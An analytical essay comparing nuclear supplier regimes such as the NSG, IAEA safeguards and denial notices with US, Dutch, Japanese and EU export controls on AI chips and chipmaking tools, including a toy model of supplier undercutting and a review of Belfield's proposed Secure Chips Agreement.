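The main American rule now in force took effect on 19 November 2026, the day BIS published it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores the licence requirements that applied before the AI Diffusion rule. These cover three groups of countries that the United States considers risky, including China, Russia and the Gulf states. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that companies there will pass chips on. American-owned data centres in these five countries are generally exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

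The same rule covers rented computing. A Chinese company that can't import accelerators can pay a data centre in another country to run its work. An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the aim was to keep remote access in line with existing limits on physical shipments.

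Whether a buyer needs a licence for the chips also depends on where its parent company is headquartered. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs one wherever it operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese-owned data centre in Germany therefore needs a licence that a German-owned one doesn't, even if their security is identical.

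In January 2026, BIS loosened its terms for China by allowing case-by-case review of chips such as the H200, subject to conditions. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the certifications an exporter must make, the first being that the chip is already on sale in the United States. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that American customers must have enough supply, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the parties must screen customers and guard against improper remote access. President Trump had also announced that the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds.

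Some of these conditions protect American buyers or raise money and have nothing to do with misuse. The laboratory test takes place before delivery, so it can confirm what the chip is but not how the buyer uses it. Only the screening and remote-access safeguards concern use, and for those BIS relies largely on what the companies tell it.

### Checking a promise

Nuclear suppliers could rely on an existing inspectorate, the IAEA, which was founded in 1957, fourteen years before the Zangger Committee first met. When the London group was arguing over full-scope safeguards, the agency already had a model agreement for them and inspectors to carry it out, so the suppliers only had to make its inspections a condition of sale. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

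Chips have no international inspectorate like the IAEA. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has only about a dozen officers posted abroad to check on American exports of every kind, and they need the host government's permission to visit. American officers are also less acceptable to host governments than international inspectors are, and a government that would let the IAEA into its reactors may not want a rival's officials in its data centres.

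A chip inspectorate would also have a harder job than the IAEA. An inspector could count the accelerators in a data centre, much as the IAEA measures nuclear material, and notice if any were missing. But an operator could use the chips for forbidden work without moving them. To detect that, the inspector would need records of what the chips had computed and for whom, which the operator would have good commercial reasons to withhold.

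### Conditions or countries

The NSG's guidelines set out what a buyer has to do. Under the 2011 text, "All States that meet the criteria" are eligible for enrichment technology, although any supplier can add its own conditions or refuse. A refused country can still see in the guidelines most of what it would have to change. Our buyer got its reactor by opening its research reactor to inspectors.

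Most chip controls begin with a list of countries. The Netherlands sets no conditions under which China could receive an EUV machine, because no promise would be enough. The January 2026 policy is a limited exception, since it covers only chips well below the current best and leaves the decision to American officials.

This is partly because there are no inspectors. If nobody can check what a buyer does with its chips, a promise of peaceful use means little, while nationality is at least easy to establish. The controls also have a different purpose. Nuclear suppliers were content for a buyer to have a large nuclear industry as long as it made no weapons. The United States wants to limit China's total computing power as well as its military use of chips, so a Chinese promise of peaceful use would not be enough even if inspectors could verify it.

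Refusing exports based on the buyer's country also gives the buyer nothing to gain from good conduct. A state that wanted nuclear imports after 1992 had a reason to accept full-scope safeguards. China has no comparable reason to open its data centres, and it has a strong reason to build its own chips. Denial is easier to administer, though, because a licensing officer can apply it in an afternoon, whereas conditions require years of checks after delivery.

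### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield has proposed making chip exports conditional on how the importing state regulates AI. An International AI Agency would set standards for regulating the most advanced AI systems and monitor whether governments comply. Under these rules, companies would have to notify their government before a very large training run, protect their models from theft, report on how they use their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. A refused state could come into compliance and apply again.

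The agreement would leave ordinary chips alone, since the ones in question are only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield would introduce it in four phases:

1. **Registry.** Every advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and sellers report each transfer. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. **Chain of custody.** Each holder signs for the chips it receives. If some disappear, the last holder is responsible, and auditors make random visits to check.
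3. **Features on the chip.** Members require chips that can prove their location, that work only in small clusters, or that slow down or stop without a regularly renewed certificate.
4. **Conditional supply.** Members withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

An auditor would check a chip's location by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. Belfield expects a chip diverted from Europe to China to answer a few microseconds late. Light takes about 27 milliseconds to cover 8,000 kilometres, so the delay would be much longer and the check should be easier than Belfield suggests.

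The first three phases mostly strengthen the existing export controls, and governments could adopt them without creating the agency. The scheme begins to resemble the NPT only in the fourth phase. Belfield thinks the whole process could take decades and that governments don't need to commit themselves yet.

Belfield considers three objections to the agreement. It would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, but the present controls already do. Countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent the division of states into trusted and untrusted, as many resent the NPT. China might see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain access.

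That last reply conflicts with Belfield's own forecast that the agency would be made up of American allies. Belfield thinks China would probably not be a member, given its rivalry with the United States, its anger over the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. China would then have to ask its rivals to certify its laws. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the proposal, because the country that the controls mainly target would still be refused. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from the start, and its inspectors measured material. Belfield's agency would have to judge whether a country's regulation was good enough, which leaves far more room for politics.

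The United States might not pass the test either. When Belfield wrote in 2024, an order by President Biden required American companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and without a substitute the main supplier of AI chips would be demanding rules abroad that it lacked at home. The scheme looks more promising for countries like Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. American officials are willing to sell to them but worry about where the chips will end up, and a registry with outside auditors could ease that worry.

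## Why suppliers undercut one another and how denial notices restrain it

A supplier undercuts another by selling a buyer what the other has refused to sell. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) try to prevent this by telling one another which buyers they have turned down. The governments that license chipmaking tools have much more money at stake, and they have announced no such system.

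### A small model of undercutting

The model below uses made-up numbers to illustrate the incentive. Suppose n countries make the same tool. As long as they all refuse to sell it to a certain buyer, each gains B a year in security. If one of them sells, it takes the whole profit, P, in the first year but gives up B. The others then start selling too, so from the second year on each country earns P/n a year and none gets B. A gain next year is worth d times the same gain now, where d, the discount factor, is less than 1.

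A country that keeps refusing collects B every year, which adds up to B/(1 − d). A country that sells collects P at once and P/n in each later year, or P + dP/(n(1 − d)) in total. Refusing pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d gives:

B ≥ P(1 − d) + dP/n

With B = 4, P = 9 and n = 3, the condition becomes 4 ≥ 9 − 6d, so d must be at least 0.83. A government will therefore hold out if it discounts the future at an interest rate of 20 per cent or less, and sell if the rate is higher.

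With n = 1, d drops out and the condition is B ≥ P. A lone supplier only compares the security gain with the profit, so with a gain of 4 and a profit of 9 it would sell. The Netherlands is the lone supplier of EUV machines, and it has kept them from China since 2019. Either the Dutch government puts a high value on refusing, or American pressure has made up the difference between the gain and the profit.

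In this model, each supplier becomes more reliable as the number of suppliers grows, because its share of the market after a breakdown gets smaller. With twenty suppliers, d only has to be about 0.58. But all twenty have to refrain from undercutting. If each does so with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the rest, all members of a group of three would refrain 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), compared with only 12 per cent for a group of twenty (0.9²⁰).

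### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone notices a sale within a year. If it takes two years, the seller collects the full P twice, the condition becomes 4 ≥ 9 − 6d², and d must be at least 0.91. A government that discounts at 10 per cent a year would refuse the sale if it expected its competitors to find out within one year, but would sell if it expected them to take two. Faster information can therefore hold a group together even if nobody's interests change.

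Suppliers can also pay one another to refuse a sale. The lone supplier prefers 9 in profit to 4 in security, but suppose its refusal also gives two allies 4 each in security. The refusal is then worth 12 to the three countries together, which exceeds the 9 in lost profit. Each ally could pay the supplier slightly more than 2.5 a year, and all three would come out ahead. The supercomputer that Kissinger wanted to let France buy was compensation of roughly this kind.

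In the model, the only punishment for selling is that the others start selling too. This threat is weak if one of them would never sell. If Japan sold China an advanced etching tool that the United States had refused to sell, American officials would probably go on refusing, and the Japanese company would keep the whole market instead of sharing it. The more determined the United States is not to sell, the less its allies have to fear from this retaliation. The United States would have to punish them in some other way, for example by withholding American parts.

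The model also gives every supplier the same B. In the three-supplier example, a country whose B is below 3 will sell no matter how patient it is, because it would earn more than B even after the market had broken up. Governments do differ this much. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that a supplier's strategic position largely explained whether it gave other countries sensitive nuclear help, such as enrichment technology. Countries that could project military power over the buyer had more to lose if the buyer got a bomb, and were less likely to help.

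Profit seems to matter more in ordinary nuclear trade than in sales of sensitive nuclear technology. Lantis studied civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and concluded that economic competition shaped suppliers' offers at least as much as strategic goals did. Chipmaking tools are commercially closer to ordinary nuclear trade, although American officials regard them as more like sensitive nuclear technology.

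### What toolmakers earn in China

The companies' financial reports give an idea of P for chipmaking tools. The table shows China's share of sales in per cent.

| Company | Financial year 2024 | Financial year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML (machines only, without servicing) | 41 | 33 |
| Tokyo Electron | 44 | 42 |
| Applied Materials | 37 | 30 |
| Lam Research | 42 | 34 |
| KLA | 43 | 33 |

Tokyo Electron's fiscal year ends in March and ASML's in December, which probably partly explains why the Japanese figure had barely fallen by 2025.

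In financial year 2023, all five shares were below 30 per cent. The shares jumped at the three American companies as well as at ASML and Tokyo Electron, so the jump after the United States introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022 doesn't by itself show undercutting. Chinese chipmakers were stocking up on tools from everyone, mostly for older kinds of chips that the controls didn't cover, while demand elsewhere was weak.

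Some undercutting still occurred. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China reported that differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. Competitors have much to gain. Applied Materials and Lam Research together sold about $16 billion of goods and services to China in financial year 2024, more than Tokyo Electron's worldwide revenue. Most of that business was legal and stayed with the American companies, but a rival that took even a tenth of it would gain about $1.6 billion in sales.

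These profits go to companies, while the security gain goes to the whole country. A toolmaker that loses a Chinese order knows exactly what the refusal cost and will complain to its government, but nobody can put a comparable figure on B.

### Gheorghe's account of the nuclear market

Gheorghe explains the spread of nuclear weapons largely by how freely suppliers could compete. India before 1974 is the main example of a buyer that exploited that competition.

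Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy commission, began by playing Western suppliers against one another. India signed a cooperation agreement with France in 1951, and the French proposed to build it a reactor. Bhabha's officials told other Western governments enough about the talks to worry them, and hinted at help from two unnamed countries. British officials feared that they were a distant third behind France and the United States. In 1955 Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor, Apsara, which used enriched uranium. The design was better than the French one and gave India more control over the technology.

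Bhabha then used the Soviet Union to get more out of the United States. In July 1955, while the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, he accepted an invitation to Moscow. India would neither confirm nor deny that it had reached an agreement there. Indian officials later told the Americans about the extras the Soviets could offer. According to Gheorghe, India got better financing, technology and terms of use from Washington this way than it would have got from Moscow. It also kept international inspectors out of its imported plants by negotiating separately with each supplier.

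Suppliers improve their offers in one-to-one talks as well as in auctions, because they know the buyer could go elsewhere.

In Gheorghe's theory, only great powers can stop this, by organising the suppliers into a cartel. That is easiest with a single great power, harder with two and hardest with several, and intense rivalry between them makes it harder still. Gheorghe tested the theory by tracing the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. The broad pattern fits the theory. Seven of the ten countries that have ever had nuclear weapons got them by 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals and suppliers had no cartel. Two more got them between 1975 and 1990. Since then, North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa has given them up.

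Ten countries are a small sample, and other things changed around the same time, above all the NPT's entry into force in 1970. The claim that the NSG was highly effective from 1975 conflicts with Stewart's argument that it only became a working regime after its meetings resumed in 1991. Pakistan built its enrichment programme before then. The cartel may have stopped sales of complete plants, which Gheorghe counts, but it did little about the trade in parts.

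Gheorghe also describes the cartel as stricter than it is, saying that one member's opposition is enough to stop a transfer. NSG members need unanimity to change their rules or grant an exemption, but each government decides on its own licences. A member that objects to another's sale can only try to dissuade the seller.

In *Market of Doom*, a book on the same theory, Gheorghe expects regulators to struggle as great powers become more numerous and their rivalry grows. This suggests the NSG will have difficulty, since its members include the United States, Russia and China. A group of chip suppliers would include only one great power, the United States, so by the same reasoning it should be easier to hold together. But the United States is also its allies' largest competitor in tools, and they may suspect that a proposed control would mainly help American companies.

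### How a denial notice works

In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, a kind of frequency changer that can drive centrifuge motors. In October 1978 they decided to require a licence to export them. An official at the Department of Trade agreed reluctantly, doubting that the control would work and worrying about its effect on ordinary trade. The official thought it essential to persuade other countries to require licences too.

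The London suppliers were no longer meeting, so Britain had to ask them one at a time. According to Stewart, it approached five countries it believed made suitable inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and then six that might be able to make them. It didn't approach others, including the Soviet Union, China and India. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

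In 1992 NSG members replaced such appeals with a standing procedure for dual-use goods, outlined in the IAEA circular of May 2026. Suppose a company in a country with an uninspected nuclear programme orders a 1,000-hertz frequency changer from a Swiss manufacturer. Swiss officials check whether the machine suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. They see an unacceptable risk that it will end up in an enrichment plant, so they refuse the licence and confidentially inform the other members through a denial notice. Members share information through an online system run by the United States.

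The company now tries a Japanese manufacturer. Japanese officials find the Swiss notice and must consult Switzerland before approving the sale. The Swiss can explain what worried them, which may be something the Japanese didn't know. Japan is then free to approve the sale, because what people often call the "no-undercut" rule requires only consultation.

Still, the duty makes sales harder to hide. Japan can't undercut Switzerland without telling the Swiss in advance or breaking the procedure. The Zangger Committee's yearly returns are much less useful for this. Members circulate them each April, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), so a competitor may learn of a sale many months too late.

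A notice can also count against the buyer, and against other buyers in its country, in later decisions. Under the dual-use guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), officials should consider whether anyone has refused the same user before. If more than one member has active notices against companies in a country, suppliers should be especially restrained about selling that country anything usable for nuclear weapons, including enrichment and reprocessing plants. The IAEA text of 2011 already contained this rule.

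The group's public documents don't specify how long a notice stays in force. The word "active" implies that notices can lapse or that the issuing government can withdraw them. By contrast, EU law, which applies a similar system among its member states, requires a government to review each refusal within three years and then revoke, amend or renew it.

The NSG's public documents also do not define how similar a second sale must be before the duty to consult applies. Other regimes and the EU use the phrase "essentially identical", which in EU law means goods with essentially the same technical characteristics going to the same user or consignee. A narrow test like this is easy for officials to apply, but a buyer can easily get around it by ordering through a new front company, unless officials recognise the buyer behind it.

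### Where notices fail

A denial notice restrains only the second supplier that a buyer asks. If the Japanese manufacturer had received the first order and Japan had approved it, there would have been no refusal to report. Officials who quietly advise a company not to apply leave no refusal on record. A government may also hesitate to send a notice, because competitors would learn from it that a customer is looking for a seller.

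Members have often been slow or careless about reporting refusals. NSG members were complaining about delays by April 1994, and moved to set up a computerised system. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit of the four main supplier regimes, found that the United States had not told the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, about any of 27 refusals between 1996 and 2001. The United States was pressing other countries to take these regimes seriously at the time, so indifference can't have been the whole reason.

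If a member consults and then sells anyway, the others have no formal remedy. The GAO gave the example of Russia, which exported nuclear fuel to India even though the US government considered this a breach of Russia's commitments.

### Goods that are not on the list

A frequency changer that reaches 590 hertz at most falls just below the threshold, so members can rely only on the 2004 catch-all clause. The clause applies if the buyer may intend to use the item, even in part, for a "nuclear explosive activity", which includes researching or building a device.

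The catch-all clause is narrower than the rule for listed goods. Under that rule, suppliers should also refuse goods for any "unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle activity", such as running an uninspected enrichment plant, which the catch-all clause doesn't mention. An official who suspects that the 590-hertz machine will go to such a plant therefore has to connect the plant to a bomb or rely on broader national law.

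The protection against undercutting is also weaker, because the guidelines only encourage members to share information about catch-all refusals. If Switzerland refuses to export the 590-hertz machine and doesn't tell anyone, Japanese officials may have no reason to look closely at an order for an ordinary industrial product.

Since October 2022, a US catch-all rule has required exporters to get a licence to send almost any American item, listed or not, to a Chinese factory they know makes advanced chips. The EU's catch-all rules mainly cover weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and surveillance, so they don't generally apply to a commercial chip factory. An American pump for such a factory can therefore need a licence when a similar European pump doesn't, and the European maker could legally undercut its American competitor.

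### Do chip-tool suppliers share refusals?

During the Cold War, Western suppliers of advanced technology had a much stronger rule than the NSG's. Stewart notes that each member of CoCom could veto the others' exports. The United States and its NATO allies dissolved CoCom in 1994. They and other countries then set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*.

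Wassenaar members don't have to consult before they undercut one another. Under the arrangement's founding rules, they report each refusal of the more sensitive dual-use goods individually, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. If a member approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years, it must notify the others on the same schedule after the approval, by which time the goods may have left. The GAO found in 2002 that about half the members missed the deadline for reporting refusals.

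For less sensitive dual-use goods, members report refusals only twice a year and in aggregate. Chipmaking tools appear to fall into this group. A Japanese official can't tell from a half-year total which Chinese factory the Dutch turned down, or for which machine, so the total doesn't help prevent a particular sale.

The Netherlands also tells other EU governments when it refuses exports of listed goods, but its main competitors in chipmaking tools are in Japan and the United States. None of the three governments has announced a system of denial notices or a duty to consult for these tools. Their officials do talk, and may tell one another about individual refusals in confidence.

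The three countries would gain little from notices about EUV machines, which have a single seller, or about tools that they all refuse to China as a matter of policy. Notices would be more useful for decisions that depend on the particular factory, such as sales of parts, older immersion machines, or etching tools just below a threshold. The nearest equivalent for these sales is the American Entity List, a public register of foreign companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. A Japanese official reviewing an application to supply a listed Chinese chipmaker can see that the United States would probably refuse, but no published rule requires the official to consult Washington first. Japanese toolmakers can also use the list to see which customers their American competitors have lost.

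## Who belongs, how members decide and what happens to outsiders

Only members of a supplier regime receive its denial notices and help decide what goes on its control list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with seven members and now has 48, any one of which can block a new rule or a new member. A group of chip suppliers would have two problems that the nuclear exporters did not. Its main target, China, is also a supplier. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but only about a dozen governments recognise it as a state.

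### How the group grew to 48

The London group stopped meeting in 1977, but governments kept joining. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page lists eleven that did so, from Finland in 1980 to Romania in 1990. Since there were no meetings, they apparently joined by declaring that they would follow the published guidelines.

After the meetings resumed, the group admitted several countries whose nuclear programmes had once worried its members. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had all enriched uranium outside international inspection, joined between 1994 and 1996 after accepting full-scope safeguards. China joined in 2004, and Serbia, the most recent member, joined in 2013.

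Members consider five factors when they judge a candidate:

- whether it can supply goods on the two lists, including goods in transit;
- whether it follows the guidelines;
- whether its export controls have a basis in law;
- whether it belongs to the NPT or an equivalent regional treaty, complies with it fully and, where appropriate, has full-scope safeguards;
- whether it supports international efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

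The membership rule's mention of transit helps explain why Malta and Cyprus belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since neither exports reactors. A chip group with the same rule would have a reason to invite Singapore and Malaysia, because many AI accelerators pass through both.

These are factors to weigh, and a candidate that falls short on one can still get in. Members adopted them in 2001, when some already expected India to apply, according to *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024). The text lists the NPT as one factor "among others". The group could hardly have made joining the NPT a strict requirement, because France was a founding member and joined the treaty only in 1992.

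The NSG decides everything by consensus, including the choice of its chair. A proposal passes unless one of the 48 member governments objects, so a government that dislikes it can let it through by staying silent. Any member can also block a change to what the group has already agreed, whether that is a strict rule or an exemption from one.

The group held its thirty-fourth plenary in Cape Town from 21 to 25 July 2025. In the *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), issued by South Africa's foreign ministry, the chair welcomed the growing number of outsiders that follow the guidelines and reported that members had discussed the geopolitical environment. The statement does not mention India or any other applicant. Members have made more progress on technical work. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, told the NPT review conference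 that members had agreed changes to the control lists after each of the 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries. In 2024 they also finished a five-year review of the rules on enrichment technology and decided not to change them.

### India's exemption

The 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade, because India kept part of its programme closed to inspectors and had tested its first device too late to count as nuclear-armed under the NPT. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to resume civil nuclear cooperation. The United States needed all 44 other members of the NSG to agree to an exception before that could happen.

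The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India offered:

- to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones in phases and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards;
- to sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian plants;
- not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lack it;
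- to set up effective export controls and match its lists and guidelines to the NSG's;
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty ending the production of fissile material for weapons.

India would have given up little that mattered to it, because its military plants stayed closed to inspectors and it chose which plants to call civilian. For that reason, the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* calls the promised Additional Protocol largely symbolic.

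Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition among members. They wanted trade with India to end if it conducted another nuclear test, and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. India rejected both conditions and demanded a "clean" exemption.

The members met in Vienna on 4 September 2008 for a meeting planned to last two days. Varadarajan (2008) reported in The Hindu that small committees drafted language on each disputed point, which American diplomats then took to the Indians to accept, change or refuse. India was not a member, yet it negotiated the terms of its own exemption almost line by line. India approved a final draft shortly before 11:30 pm on the second day, but Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had still not agreed.

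Condoleezza Rice, the American Secretary of State, lobbied governments by phone, and India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the pledge not to test nuclear weapons. The three holdouts gave way on 6 September. According to Lewis (2008), a nonproliferation scholar, China had apparently worked behind the scenes to block the exemption until Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao. The decision was officially a consensus, though one diplomat told Reuters that the room greeted it with "complete silence".

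The exemption lets members sell India listed goods for civilian plants under safeguards. At each plenary, they must tell one another which transfers they have approved. The group will meet and consult if a member thinks events justify it, but the text does not cut off trade after a nuclear test. New Zealand declared that it would expect the exemption to become "null and void" after a test, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements, but these commit only the governments that made them. Ending the exemption would take a consensus, so any member that wanted to keep selling to India could prevent it.

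The objectors eventually got most of what they wanted on enrichment and reprocessing. American diplomats had persuaded them to drop the ban by pointing to criteria for such sales that the group was already negotiating. The criteria members adopted in 2011 required the buyer to be a party to the NPT, a condition that excludes India.

The exemption is still disputed. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) summarised both sides. Defenders said that India already had nuclear technology, had suffered for decades under an unfair embargo and was too big to ignore. Critics said that the group had broken its own rule on full-scope safeguards for strategic reasons that had little to do with nonproliferation.

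The critics seem right about the motive, since Bush's officials saw India as a counterweight to China. Defenders can fairly say that a country that once tried to evade the group's controls now applies them to its own exports. The exemption's worst feature may be that it names one country. The members could have set conditions that any state outside the treaty could try to meet, and Pakistan would then have known how to qualify. India has since imported uranium, but Hibbs notes that none of the twelve power reactors it planned with American and French companies had materialised by late 2024, mainly because of India's law on who pays for an accident.

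### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan asked for the same treatment as India and didn't get it. China sold it reactors anyway.

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it already had contracts for two power reactors at Chashma, Pakistan. Hibbs (2011) reports in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that, according to people present, China gave the other members a list of what it still owed Pakistan under an older cooperation agreement and told them it would sell no more reactors after these two. In March 2010, Hibbs found a display panel at a nuclear industry exhibition in Beijing on which a subsidiary of the state company CNNC listed two more reactors for Chashma among its projects.

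Several members, including the United States, asked China to explain itself at the plenary in New Zealand that June. Chinese officials replied only that their exports would follow the guidelines. Many delegates took them to mean that the old agreement covered the new reactors too. The United States rejected that interpretation, but the members had no common position, and China went ahead with the reactors.

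Accounts of the earlier agreement differ. The Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*, citing the Arms Control Association, describes a contract negotiated in 2003 that members widely understood to cover only the first two reactors. Hibbs wrote in 2024 that China dates its supply agreements for all the reactors to before 1992. The full-scope safeguards rule exempts agreements made before 3 April 1992, so a 2003 contract would not qualify, and China would have to rely on what the members accepted when it joined. The group's meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare China's claim with the list it gave in 2004.

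China has now supplied or begun building five reactors beyond the two the members accepted. It built two more at Chashma and two much larger ones at Karachi, which were the first exports of its Hualong One design. In June 2023, Pakistan signed a $4.8 billion contract for another Hualong One at Chashma, according to World Nuclear News' *Ceremony marks first concrete for Pakistan unit*, and construction began in December 2024.

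The reactors China supplied to Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, so the sales met the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 rule, which requires safeguards on exported items. They did not meet its 1992 rule, which requires safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear activities, but China never said that this rule was wrong or that it was free to ignore it. Membership seems to have limited China to one customer and obliged it to justify the sales, but could not stop a government that had decided to help an ally. Russia had similarly supplied fuel for an Indian power plant after 1992, saying that refusing would create a safety risk.

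In 2011 Hibbs, Toby Dalton and George Perkovich proposed that the group set criteria under which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civilian trade, but the members did not adopt them. Hibbs thought that quietly tolerating the Chinese sales would further damage the group's credibility after the exemption for India, and the sales since then suggest that members accepted that damage.

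### India's application for membership

India applied to join the NSG in 2016, and Pakistan applied the same year with Chinese encouragement. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, worked with American officials on criteria that would admit India and could later apply to Pakistan. One government objected to the procedure, and others suspected the criteria favoured India.

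India wants the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to judge it on its own record. China insists on the same criteria for every state outside the NPT, which would open a path for Pakistan. If India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's membership indefinitely. Members could ask India to promise not to, but India would then have fewer rights than the other members.

By some accounts, China alone blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2016. Hibbs found in 2024 that a significant number of other members also opposed admitting India or Pakistan for now. Between 2016 and 2018, India joined the other three main supplier regimes, including Wassenaar, partly to show that it was ready for the NSG. This may have backfired, because an official from an NSG government told Hibbs that India had been "difficult" in those regimes.

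India is still gathering support for its application. In June 2026, during a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to it, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. India would mostly gain status and a voice in the rules. Membership would change little in its nuclear trade, because the exemption already lets it import what it needs for civilian plants, and the group's consensus rule makes the exemption almost impossible to revoke. Jordan and Namibia have also applied, and the group has made no decision on any applicant since 2018.

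### Russia's veto in Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers the goods a chip group would care about, and it also decides by consensus. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, India and Russia. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block new controls on emerging technologies.

Russia has not blocked everything. At the December 2025 plenary, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some underwater lights, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Russia has also let the NSG's lists change every year. This pattern fits Russia's interests. It gains when fewer countries can build a nuclear weapon, but Western controls on chips and chipmaking tools target Russia itself, so it has no reason to help improve them.

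The other members could still copy the blocked text into their own laws, and Spain began doing so in 2023. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* also names France, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and warns that their lists could differ in wording and coverage. Britain added quantum computers, chipmaking technology and some other items in April 2024. The United States followed in September 2024 with a similar set of items and let exporters ship them without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. That exemption gives other governments a reason to copy the list without a vote.

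The EU has one dual-use list for all its members, and Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains that the European Commission has little power to add items that no international regime has agreed to control. In May 2024, trade ministers were considering a new law to get around this limit, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

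On 23 May 2025 the EU member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, partly as members of Wassenaar. Because the governments had accepted these commitments together, they could count as international commitments even though Wassenaar as a whole had never adopted them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites them as grounds for the new entries, which cover quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, integrated circuits and some 3D printers. The regulation took effect on 15 November 2025, after the European Parliament and the member states had two months to object.

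In September 2026 the Commission updated the list again. The new items included equipment for developing and inspecting EUV masks, machines that clean wafers one at a time, and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Some of the changes came from decisions Wassenaar members made together in 2025, and others from further commitments among EU states.

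SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that the states acting outside Wassenaar mostly adopted items that members had proposed and discussed inside it. Even with Russia's veto, then, experts from the other 41 governments can still draft a common text in Vienna, and each government can enact it at home. But Wassenaar's rules for reporting refusals don't automatically cover items it has not adopted, so governments that enact the text must arrange separately to tell one another which buyers they have turned away.

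### A chip group without China

The nuclear exporters could include the Soviet Union, and later China, because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. A chip group would have a different aim. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, want the United States to rally its partners to keep China from getting tools that matter to its military ambitions. No Chinese government would join a group with that purpose, and leaving China out denies it the kind of veto over new controls that Russia has in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

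China, though, would be an unusual outsider because it is the toolmakers' largest customer and also makes its own tools and AI accelerators. It could offer these to buyers whom the group refused or who disliked its conditions. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, an outsider to the nuclear suppliers' group, undercut its controls by passing enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Huawei's factories can't yet make enough accelerators to supply such buyers on a large scale, but the group's rules would not keep their output low.

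China also has export controls. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms and some other AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to transfer abroad. Since August 2023 it has also required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. The commerce ministry cited national security as the reason, as Western governments do for their own controls.

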